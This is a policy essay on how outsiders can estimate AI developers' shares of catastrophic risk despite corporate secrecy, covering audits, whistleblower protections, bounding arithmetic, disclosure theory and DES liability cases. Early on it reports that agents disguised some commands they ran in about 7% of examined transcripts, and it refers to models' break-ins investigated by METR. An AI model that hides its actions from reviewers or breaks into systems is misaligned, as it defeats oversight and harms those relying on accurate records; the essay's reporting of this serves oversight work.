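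OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other fact that wasn't already public. Airlines don't normally have that power over reports on air crashes. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI has only the investigators' word that the other removals were harmless. OpenAI also published its own report, which the investigators hadn't seen beforehand, and they didn't check its claims.

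Even a complete transcript can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though always on a small scale.

METR would like much more access for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough one requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and permission to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. Six days would not have been enough for all that. Anthropic has since agreed to a longer investigation of its models' break-ins. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and allows it to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and receive confidential information from employees. METR's list of publications up to 5 November does not include the results.

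Governments also test some models before their release, through the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of the filters that screen dangerous requests, so that testers could look for weaknesses. Much less is public about how long such tests last or who can edit the results.

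Pre-release tests usually cover a model only if its developer plans to release it. METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day the model came out. Anyone relying on such tests would miss a model that the company never releases, and the months when staff used a model before the testers got access.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues want these occasional reviews to develop into regular audits, in which independent experts would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company instead of one model, including its internal deployments, training processes and compute allocation. Such an audit could therefore cover every input to a risk share.

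Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more and take less on trust. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no current audit can establish that a developer has no further unreleased model.

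Even then, the public might see only a summary or a redacted version, while full reports would go to company boards and executives and in some cases to regulators. Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as models and safeguards change. An estimator who combined one company's audit from March with another's from November would be comparing different stages of the industry's development.

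Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations might gain work if audits became standard. To limit conflicts of interest, the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that a separate body supervise the auditors. METR, which raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, avoids one conflict by refusing payment for assessments like the one at OpenAI, but it still needs developers to invite it back.

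Access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but developers who want to limit access can still cite such cases.

### New arrangements since September 2026

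In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see internal deployments, unreleased models and incidents as they arise, whereas a reviewer sees documents that the company has selected. It isn't clear whether they will learn how the company divides its compute or be able to publish without its approval. METR's list of publications up to early November mentions no embedded team at either company, though the companies may have chosen other evaluators.

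Governor Newsom of California signed two laws on independent assessment in September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

These laws partly make up for the removal of independent audits from SB 53. An earlier version of the bill required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cited the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned, which used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can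 distort public understanding.

An assessment of compliance can cover only what the law requires, though. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose their compute or list their internal models, so an assessor could find a company fully compliant without learning either. The assessor could check whether the company had reported every qualifying incident and sent the state its summaries of internal risk. CIO Dive describes a framework for audits but no requirement that developers undergo them, so a developer can probably avoid them until Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028. It is also unclear how much of an assessment the public would see.

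In a report for the Carnegie Endowment published two months after Newsom signed the bills, Ziosi and colleagues say they believe California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. They start from the dilemma that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. Verification is therefore more important than the law's modest duties might suggest, because an uncaught mistake in a company's report could also influence the next law.

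The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor of internal controls could check whether a company follows its own procedures for approving a model's internal use or investigating an incident, but this would not measure either input. Most of the leading American developers signed the accord, so audits would help with the denominator if auditors asked every company the same questions. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and no audit appears to have been published yet.

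### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a model or an incident that an evaluator never thought to ask about. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects two groups of them from retaliation:

- Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. Examples are a critical safety incident that the company failed to report and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.
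- A "covered employee" can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees under SB 53. A broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team. The difference matters a great deal when an employee reports a break-in, because most of the break-ins of 2026 apparently didn't count as critical safety incidents. A developer that did not report such a break-in broke no reporting duty under SB 53, so an employee who told the state about it might be protected only if they were a covered employee and believed the break-in revealed a catastrophic danger. An employee who reported only how many chips the company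 used, or that it had an unreleased model, would probably have no protection.

Contractors are in neither group, although AI companies often use them to test models. Outside evaluators have no protection either, so a company could stop working with an evaluator that reported it to the state.

When a company keeps its compute secret, its employees may also be unsure whether the law protects them as whistleblowers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. A safety researcher at another company who wanted to report a catastrophic risk might first have to show that the employer had trained a model above the law's compute threshold.

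Early drafts of SB 53 protected many more people. Winshell (2025) compared successive versions of the bill in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press. The early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and the state's expert panel had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, introduced the narrower definition. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, objected that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause enough damage.

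Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change to Winshell. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which had legitimate trade secrets to guard. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. He called the law a bold new step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may be legal. Winshell replies that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already do this and also protect contractors.

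Winshell's comparison goes too far in listing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger in advance, and any employee can report a broken legal duty whether or not anyone has been hurt. Gandhi's argument about trade secrets also has a weakness. Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict whom a whistleblower may tell, but SB 53 already does that by protecting reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, without explicitly protecting reports to the press or the public. Excluding contractors adds little protection for trade secrets and leaves officials with fewer sources.

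Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards every quarter what employees have reported through it. But the labour commissioner's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. An employee can also sue, and the company then bears the burden of proof. Tech Policy Press expects gaps in the law's definitions and remedies to make such cases long and expensive. Shares in the company may matter more to an employee than these protections. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 doesn't mention such clawbacks.

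A whistleblower's report would reach officials but not the public, because the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests, as it did developers' own incident reports. The attorney general could learn from a whistleblower's report that a developer had hidden an incident, while outsiders continued to calculate that developer's share of catastrophic risk without knowing about the incident.

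## Computing a share from incomplete facts

Even with audits and whistleblowers, an estimator will have only a range for most inputs. A range for every developer is enough to calculate the lowest and highest share each could have.

### The lowest and highest possible share

A developer's share goes up when its own figure rises and down when a rival's does. It is therefore lowest when the developer's own figure is at the bottom of its range and every rival's is at the top, and highest in the opposite case. Write $l_i$ and $h_i$ for the low and high ends of developer $i$'s range. The limits are then

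$$\text{lowest } s_i = \frac{l_i}{l_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_j} \qquad\qquad \text{highest } s_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} l_j}$$

The table applies these formulas to three invented developers that have all the compute between them, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4–2.0 | 31% | 61% |
| B | 0.8–1.6 | 19% | 46% |
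| C | 0.5–1.5 | 12% | 41% |

A's lowest share, for example, is 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 1.6 + 1.5), and its highest is 2.0 ÷ (2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5). The highest shares add up to 148%, so they can't all be true at once. If A has its highest share, 61%, then B has 24% and C has 15%.

A is probably the largest, but an outsider can't be certain. If A has 1.4 million and B has 1.6 million, B's share is larger, and even C could be ahead of A. An outsider can check a ranking by comparing the ranges for compute, because the ranges for shares can mislead. If A's range were 1.7 to 2.0 million, for example, A would be ahead of B in every case, yet A's share could be as low as 35% and B's as high as 42%. Those two shares can't occur together, because A has 35% only if C has 1.5 million, and B has 42% only if C has 0.5 million.

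A developer can do little by itself to narrow the range for its own share. If A published an exact figure of 1.7 million, its share could still be anywhere from 35% to 57%. If C published a figure of 1.0 million instead, A's range would shrink more, to between 35% and 53%. Information about the total would also narrow the range. If chip makers' records showed that the three had 4.0 million between them, A's share would be between 35% and 50%, even if none of the three had disclosed anything.

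### Why a simulation gives a narrower range

A's share is 61% only if its own figure is at the top of its range and both rivals' figures are at the bottom of theirs. A Monte Carlo simulation would rarely produce that combination. If every value within each range is equally likely and the three figures are independent, 90% of A's simulated shares fall between about 36% and 53%. That interval is 17 percentage points wide, while the limits in the table are 30 points apart.

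The simulation's answer is narrower because of those two extra assumptions, and the second is doubtful. If an error in the estimate of Nvidia's sales makes all three figures too low by the same proportion, the shares don't change. But if A and B compete for a fixed supply of chips, a high figure for A tends to go with a low one for B, which makes extreme shares more likely. The limits of 31% and 61% hold in both cases.

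The bounds on a developer's share hold only if the ranges for compute are right. Estimators often give 90% intervals, such as Epoch AI's 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI, instead of firm limits. Three independent 90% intervals all contain their true values only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time, so the range the formulas produce from them usually contains the true share but isn't guaranteed to.

Economists call this approach partial identification, because the evidence narrows the answer to a range without identifying a single number. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, developed much of it. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski 2003) stresses that every inference needs assumptions as well as data. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* describes his "Law of Decreasing Credibility" as a dilemma in choosing those assumptions: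 stronger ones lead to more powerful conclusions, but people have less reason to believe them. For A, a range of 31% to 61% requires few assumptions, and narrowing it to 36% to 53% requires more. It would be sensible to publish both ranges.

### When risk is not proportional to compute

So far, a developer with twice the compute has had twice the risk. This is convenient, but nobody has established it. If the most powerful models are disproportionately dangerous, risk might grow with the square of compute, so that twice the compute means four times the risk. To calculate the shares, square each end of every range and use the same formulas:

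| Developer | Risk proportional to compute | Risk proportional to compute squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31–61% | 29–82% |
| B | 19–46% | 9–54% |
| C | 12–41% | 4–46% |

All three ranges widen, because squaring magnifies the differences between companies. A's highest figure is 2.5 times B's lowest, but its square is 6.25 times the square of B's. If risk grew more slowly than compute, in proportion to its square root, A's range would narrow to between 32% and 47%. An estimator who doesn't know which of the three relationships between compute and risk is right can only put A's share between 29% and 82%, and no disclosure about compute will show which one is right.

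Differences in how carefully companies work have a similar effect. If risk is proportional to compute, but one company's risk per unit of compute could be up to twice another's, A's share could be anywhere from 18% to 75%. The same arithmetic works for other measures, such as a share of incidents.

### Filling in a missing figure

Now suppose that A and B publish exact figures of 1.8 and 1.2 million, while C publishes nothing. Outsiders still believe that C has between 0.5 and 1.5 million. They could keep that whole range, assume an average, or assume the worst about C because it withheld its figure:

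| Rule | C's compute | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole range | 0.5–1.5 | 40–51% | 27–34% | 14–33% |
| Assume the average | 1.0 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Assume the worst | 1.5 | 40% | 27% | 33% |

Keeping the whole range is the most honest option, but an insurer or a tax authority would need a single number.

Assuming that C has an average amount of compute does produce a single share, and the assumption is reasonable if C's silence has nothing to do with how much compute it has. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". The lecture notes *Partial Identification* illustrate the idea with house sales. Suppose the owners of 70 out of 100 houses put them up for sale, and 42 sell. If the other 30 had been listed, all of them might have sold, or none, so the proportion that would sell is between 42% and 72%. If the unlisted houses are like the listed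 ones, we can ignore them, and the answer is 42 ÷ 70 = 60%. But owners may well have kept a house off the market because they thought it wouldn't sell, and a developer may withhold a figure because it is embarrassing.

An estimator with no range for C might use the average compute of the companies that did publish. C's estimated share would then be a third, or a tenth in a group of ten, whatever its real compute. A company with half of the industry's compute could therefore greatly reduce its estimated share by not publishing its compute.

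The worst-case rule removes this reward for silence. If C has fewer than 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it can lower its share by publishing its total. But the rule also puts A and B at the bottom of their ranges, which biases the result in their favour. The rule also needs a credible upper limit for C. If outsiders knew only that 6 million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for worldwide, the rule would assign C two thirds of the risk.

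The rule needs care when more than one company withholds its figure. Suppose B does so too and could have 0.8 to 1.6 million. B's highest possible share is then 41% and C's is 37%, but the two can't occur together, because B's is possible only if C has very little compute and C's only if C has a lot. An estimator who wants shares that add up to 100% should set each company's compute to the top of its range, which gives B 33% and C 31%.

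### Whether silence is bad news

Economic theory offers some support for assuming the worst. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently proved what is sometimes called the disclosure theorem. Under certain conditions, everyone with information discloses it, because others would take silence to mean the worst possible news. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, presents this as a complete solution to the problem of companies knowing more than investors.

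Suppose that five developers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders know these five figures but not which developer has which, and every developer wants to appear small. If all five are silent, outsiders assume that each has the average, 3 million. The developers with 1 and 2 million therefore publish their figures. The average for the remaining three is 4 million, so the developer with 3 million publishes as well. The developer with 4 million then publishes too, because outsiders would otherwise assume it has 4.5 million. Outsiders can now infer that the last developer has 5 million, even if it stays silent.

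Economists call this process unravelling. According to *False Modesty*, the classic result means that even bad news is worth disclosing, because people will otherwise suspect something worse. AI developers haven't behaved this way, and they reveal especially little about their training compute.

One explanation is that publishing a figure may hurt a company, for instance by helping rivals. Suppose it does as much harm as appearing to have an extra 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the company with 3 million stayed silent, outsiders would put it at 4 million, so publishing would lower their estimate by only 1 million. It therefore stays silent, as do the two larger companies. Anyone who then assumes the worst about all three will overestimate the smallest one's compute by 2 million.

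A later lesson in *Disclosure models* adds that a silent company may have no information to disclose. This is unlikely for compute but quite possible for incidents, because the company may never have searched its logs. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that searched and hid the results.

The theorem also holds only if outsiders can check what companies publish. If the company with 5 million could claim to have 1 million, a published figure would mean little, and honest companies would gain nothing by publishing theirs. This is a serious problem for claims about unreleased models, which outsiders can't check against a supplier's invoice.

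Legitimate security reasons can mean that a company's silence is no evidence of bad news. If it never publishes details of its data centres, whatever they are, outsiders can't infer from its silence how large the data centres are. A good reputation can have the same effect. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study of restaurants in which those with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with fairly high ratings did, to stand out from worse ones.

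Developers sometimes want to look large, because having a lot of compute may impress investors and customers. That could be why OpenAI published its power capacity. A company that mainly cares about investors might not disclose its compute because it has less than people think.

Better outside estimates could make companies less willing to publish their own figures. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) models several parties who can each disclose evidence. When disclosure is costly, under some conditions, one party's disclosure makes the others less willing to disclose, and better information from elsewhere can leave the audience worse off. When concealment is costly, one party's disclosure encourages the others to disclose. A fine for withholding a figure might therefore do more to get companies to publish than appeals to their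 goodwill.

### How courts divided liability for DES

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California introduced market-share liability for the drug DES, and American judges then had to deal with missing sales figures. To divide the damages, courts needed to know how much DES each company had sold to prevent miscarriages, and how much all companies had sold for that purpose.

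A footnote illustrates how the payments would even out over many cases. If a company sold a fifth of the drug and every plaintiff could identify the manufacturer, the company would pay all the damages in about a fifth of the cases. Under market-share liability it pays a fifth of the damages in every case, which comes to the same amount. This works because every company made DES to the same formula, so each pill carried the same risk and a company's share of sales equalled its share of the risk. AI models are not interchangeable in this way.

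Even sales figures were hard to find. The drug companies argued that none existed, that doctors had also prescribed DES for other purposes, and that it was unclear which years and places to count. The court left these problems for the trial and accepted that nobody would ever know the shares exactly. It required plaintiffs to sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the market but declined to set a number, although a law review article had suggested 75% to 80%. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the plaintiff said that Squibb was the second-largest seller in the country, but the court decided that its 10% share was too small. A 10% share left a 90% chance that another company had made the pills.

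Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, complained that "substantial" could mean anything and that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He would have accepted market data as evidence that a particular company was probably responsible, but not as a way to divide liability among several. *Sindell v. Abbott Labs*, a note in the *California Law Review*, questioned some of the court's factual assumptions and warned of significant social costs. *Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability* reports that some courts in other states found *Sindell* unpersuasive and rejected the doctrine.

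The doubts about data turned out to be justified. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals described years of litigation over market shares in California, where the parties had tried smaller areas before settling on the national market. Even the number of manufacturers was uncertain. The New York court counted about 300, a hundred more than the California court had.

New York therefore used the national market from the start, but for a different reason. Each company would pay according to the risk of injury it had created for the public at large, which is very close to a risk share. A company would have to pay even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pills. Judge Mollen objected that no other state with collective liability for DES denied companies this defence. His objection has force in a lawsuit over one person's injury,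 but a risk share concerns the danger a company creates, regardless of who is hurt.

When companies' figures were missing, Washington State courts presumed under *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* that all the defendants remaining in a case had equal shares. *George v. Parke-Davis* confirms that a company could replace this presumption by proving its actual share. With four defendants, each would start at 25%. If one proved that it had only 10%, the other three would have to cover the remaining 90%, or 30% each. Small companies therefore had a reason to prove their shares, and each one that did increased the amount owed by those that did not.

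In *Brown v. Superior Court*, the plaintiff asked the California Supreme Court to increase the shares of the companies she had sued until they covered all her damages. The court refused because those companies would then have paid for harm from other companies' products. If the companies she sued had 60% of the market, she could recover only 60% of her damages. Someone estimating AI risk could likewise leave part of the total unassigned, but would need a reliable figure for the total.

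An older case, *Summers v. Tice*, comes closer to the worst-case rule. Two hunters had fired towards the plaintiff, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. Each hunter was liable for all the damages unless he could show that he hadn't caused the injury. The New York Court of Appeals explained that without such a rule both defendants would keep silent and the plaintiff would get nothing. The court thought the rule generally suits cases in which the defendants know more than the plaintiff, which the DES makers did not, because a generation had passed. AI developers know more than outsiders about their own compute, so the argument for penalizing silence is stronger for them than it was for the drug companies.

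### Secrecy with good reasons

The worst-case rule can still punish a company that is secretive for good reasons. Suppose C has 0.5 million H100-equivalents and keeps this quiet because it doesn't want to encourage a race. Its true share is 14%, but the rule assigns it 33%. If A, B and C had to cover the $400 billion in Friedman's example of shared liability, C's bill would rise from $57 billion to $133 billion. A and B would pay less than they should, although their own risk hadn't changed.

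The objection is weaker for total compute, which a company can usually reveal without helping attackers, than for details of unreleased models and their monitoring. A rule meant to measure risk might increase it by pushing companies to publish those details.

C could instead give its figure to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would use the true number, and the worst-case rule would apply only to companies that refused to do so. This answers most of the objection for compute, since a few totals are easy to protect and an official can check them against suppliers' invoices. It is less convincing for unreleased models, because descriptions of them are harder to check and would do more damage if they leaked.

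The regulator would also have to be careful about what it published. If it announced that A's share was exactly 45%, anyone could divide A's published 1.8 million by 0.45 to get a total of 4.0 million, then subtract the figures for A and B to find that C had 1.0 million. If the regulator said only that C's share was between 20% and 30%, outsiders could work out only that C had between 0.75 and 1.29 million. Bank supervisors already use such bands.

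The larger difficulty is that no regulator can do this yet, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to report their total compute. Until a regulator collects that figure, C can avoid the penalty only by publishing it, so keeping the whole range is the fairer way to treat C's silence.

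## Which risk-share measures fail under secrecy

Compute is only one possible basis for a risk share. An estimator could also divide risk by capability, revenue or number of incidents, or try to judge directly how much danger each developer adds. These measures depend on different facts, so secrecy harms some of them much more than others. Four questions show how badly:

- Can an outsider calculate the measure?
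- Does the ranking of developers hold up when every figure could lie anywhere in its range?
- Whose share does ordinary secrecy make too low, and whose too high?
- Can a developer lower its measured share by hiding something?

A measure can fail on all four and still be the fairest in principle, but then nobody can apply it.

### Share of all compute

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) names compute and revenue from AI products as inputs for dividing the excess costs of a catastrophe among frontier firms. Outsiders can calculate a developer's share of compute better than most other measures. The table applies the range formulas to the 90% intervals for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's launch post, as if the five American developers in that post had all the compute.

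| Developer | Share from central estimates | Lowest to highest share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 16–42% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 14–44% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 11–33% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 8–31% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 6–16% |

Outsiders can still partly rank the developers. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind, that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth. On this evidence, an insurer could reasonably charge SpaceXAI less than OpenAI, but it couldn't tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind should pay the most.

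The choice of denominator changes developers' shares far more than their order. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's working total at about 16 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI had 11%. With a different denominator, that percentage would change, but OpenAI would still have had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic.

When ordinary secrecy leaves some developers out of the count, it hides their share and inflates everyone else's. If uncounted Chinese developers together had another 1.5 million H100-equivalents, including them would lower OpenAI's share of the group's computing capacity from 28% to 23%.

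A big company can't easily hide a data centre, but it may be able to move compute off its own books. According to Epoch AI, about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those cloud companies, rather than Anthropic, paid for that compute, as Microsoft does for the OpenAI models it sells, Anthropic's measured compute would fall by about a tenth, even though the same models would be doing the same work on the same chips.

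### Share of compute in final training runs

The EU and the three American states use the training compute of individual models to decide whom their laws cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes also using it to set fees for a mandatory government insurance programme. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the run's "effective compute", which is its FLOP multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are.

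*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why lawmakers like training compute: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. These advantages mostly help officials, while the public's estimate for a closed model can be wrong by a factor of ten. If we know only that two developers each used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, either one's share of their combined compute could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

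Even exact figures would favour companies that do more of their work outside final runs. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion on R&D compute. If one puts 9.6% of it into final runs and the other 22.6%, the lowest and highest percentages that Denain and Wu found, their shares of the combined final-run compute are 30% and 70% despite equal budgets.

Distillation also makes a follower's share too low. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's training compute wouldn't include the compute Anthropic used to develop Claude.

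Trout's efficiency factor would correct for better training methods if the government agency estimating it knew those methods, but companies have a strong incentive to keep their best ones secret. If two developers used the same number of FLOP and one was secretly three times as efficient, they would pay equal fees even though the more efficient one accounted for 75% of their combined effective compute.

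A developer could also shift work from the final training run into experiments, or use more compute at inference. Trout describes a similar weakness in American nuclear insurance, where the government charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output. The fee gave operators a reason to limit a plant's size, but no reason to take other precautions.

### Lead in capability

A model's capability is a closer proxy for its risk than training compute is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy. Many developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But neither Friedman nor Trout lists benchmark scores as an input, and it isn't clear that anyone has proposed using them to divide responsibility.

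Anyone can look up the scores of public models, but a ranking of developers based on them may be wrong. Suppose that A's best public model scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and B's scores 157, so A appears to lead by 3 points. A releases every model as soon as it is ready, while B holds each model back for four months. If B's models improve by 15 points a year, its best internal model scores 5 points more than its best public one, or 162, which puts B ahead of A by 2.

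At that rate, a 3-point gap represents only about ten weeks of progress, so a difference in release lag of more than ten weeks can reverse it. A 15-point gap is much harder to reverse, because the company behind would need to hold its models back about a year longer than its rival. Public scores can therefore separate the leaders from companies far behind them, but they can't reliably rank the leaders.

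The scores are also hard to convert into shares, because the index has no meaningful zero. Dividing 160 by the sum of the two public scores gives A 50.5%. If we count only points above 150, A has 10 of 17, or 59%. Estimating shares requires a rule for how danger grows with capability. If danger doubled every 5 points, A's share would be 60% on the public scores, but B's would be 57% on the internal ones. Nobody knows whether danger doubles every 5 points or every 20, or whether it jumps when a model acquires one particular skill.

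Secrecy here always favours the company that keeps its best model off the market longest, because the company can lower its measured share of risk this way without falsifying anything.

### Reach of deployment

Revenue, users and tokens processed all indicate how widely people use a developer's models. Lawmakers seem to prefer revenue. New York first defined large frontier developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it switched to revenue. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* combines revenue with spending on AI development. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending over three years.

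The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act that takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the state's costs of administering the law, but it doesn't specify what the shares are in proportion to. Five developers would each pay 20% if the state divided the costs equally, but the one with the most revenue would pay the most if the state divided them by revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, but it doesn't connect this to the charge. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders will at least know which developers to count.

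Revenue is the most reliable figure for companies that publish audited accounts, but it is harder to compare between companies. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of what customers paid for its models through Microsoft, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has received no share since April. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for Claude through cloud companies, so the same spending adds more to its revenue than to OpenAI's. At Google and Meta, outsiders also have to guess how much advertising or cloud revenue comes from frontier models.

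User counts avoid this problem but treat very different uses alike. OpenAI has around a billion users, and someone who asks for a recipe counts as much as someone who runs a hundred agents all day. Token counts would measure activity better if every company published them on the same basis. But the developer of an open model may not have this figure, because nobody can count the tokens that strangers generate on their own computers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that developers may lack information about their models' downstream impact.

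Napel and Welter, two economists who study how to divide cartel damages, object to dividing them in proportion to profits because benefiting from harm isn't the same as causing it. The same objection applies to measuring an AI developer's share of risk by its revenue, since a developer with few customers could still train the model that causes a catastrophe.

A more serious fault of measures of reach is that they give no weight to a model that only its developer uses. A company could spend $9 billion on AI development over three years, sell nothing, and not count as a large frontier developer under the July bill. An established company could lower its measured share by withdrawing its best model from sale and using it only for research. Complete disclosure of revenue, users and tokens wouldn't fix this, because the true figures for such a model would all be zero.

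### AI-run research inside the company

This measure is supposed to capture internal use, but outsiders have almost no data on it. If an estimator used only detailed published figures and counted developers that publish none as zero, Anthropic would have 100% of the world's AI-run research. It isn't clear that anyone has proposed apportioning responsibility this way.

An estimator can't calculate a developer's share from percentages such as Anthropic's 26% without also knowing how much research each company does. Suppose that AI leads 26% of projects at a company with 1,000 projects and 10% at one with 5,000. That is 260 projects at the first company and 500 at the second, so the company with the lower percentage accounts for 66% of all AI-led projects.

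Accounting might provide a rough substitute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking compute as a percentage of all R&D spending:

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{all R\&D spending, including staff}} \times 100$$

As AI does more of the work, spending on compute should grow relative to spending on people. The paper rates measuring compute's share of R&D spending as highly feasible, because companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions could make the results comparable. If OpenAI spent around $8 billion of its $19 billion in R&D expenses on compute in 2025, its share was about 42%. But the share also rises when chips become more expensive or a company trains a bigger model, even if people still direct all the research. The paper recommends combining this measure with another metric to distinguish spending on inference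 from spending on training.

A regulator would find it hard to catch a company that understated its use of AI. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data. Both states also require developers to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Nuclear regulation is much stricter. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

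Secrecy makes the estimated share of risk too low for every company that publishes less than its rivals. A company can easily hide an agent by calling it a tool, classifying its work as routine engineering, or leaving it out of a survey.

### Count of incidents

Trout describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for courts to add punitive damages to harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks, meaning disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. If an AI system caused a modest loss in a way that suggested it could have caused an enormous one, its developer would pay far more than the loss. This would make past incidents a basis for responsibility, but it wouldn't divide a fixed total among companies.

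Trout doubts that courts could do this well. Correlates of uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and judges' and juries' estimates would vary widely. He also thinks developers might benefit more from good lawyers than from better safeguards.

The public can count known incidents, but the count depends on how many each developer detects and discloses, so a ranking of developers based on it may be backwards. A developer can reduce its count without concealing anything it knows. Suppose A and B each have 20 incidents, detect half, and disclose all they detect. Each reports 10, or 50% of the reported total. If B cuts its monitoring budget and detects only a quarter of its incidents, it reports 5 and its share falls to 33%, even though it has become more dangerous.

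Assuming the worst about a company that doesn't disclose its incidents doesn't work well. The supply of chips limits how much compute a company can have, but there is no comparable limit on incidents, since a company that has never searched its logs could have missed three or three thousand.

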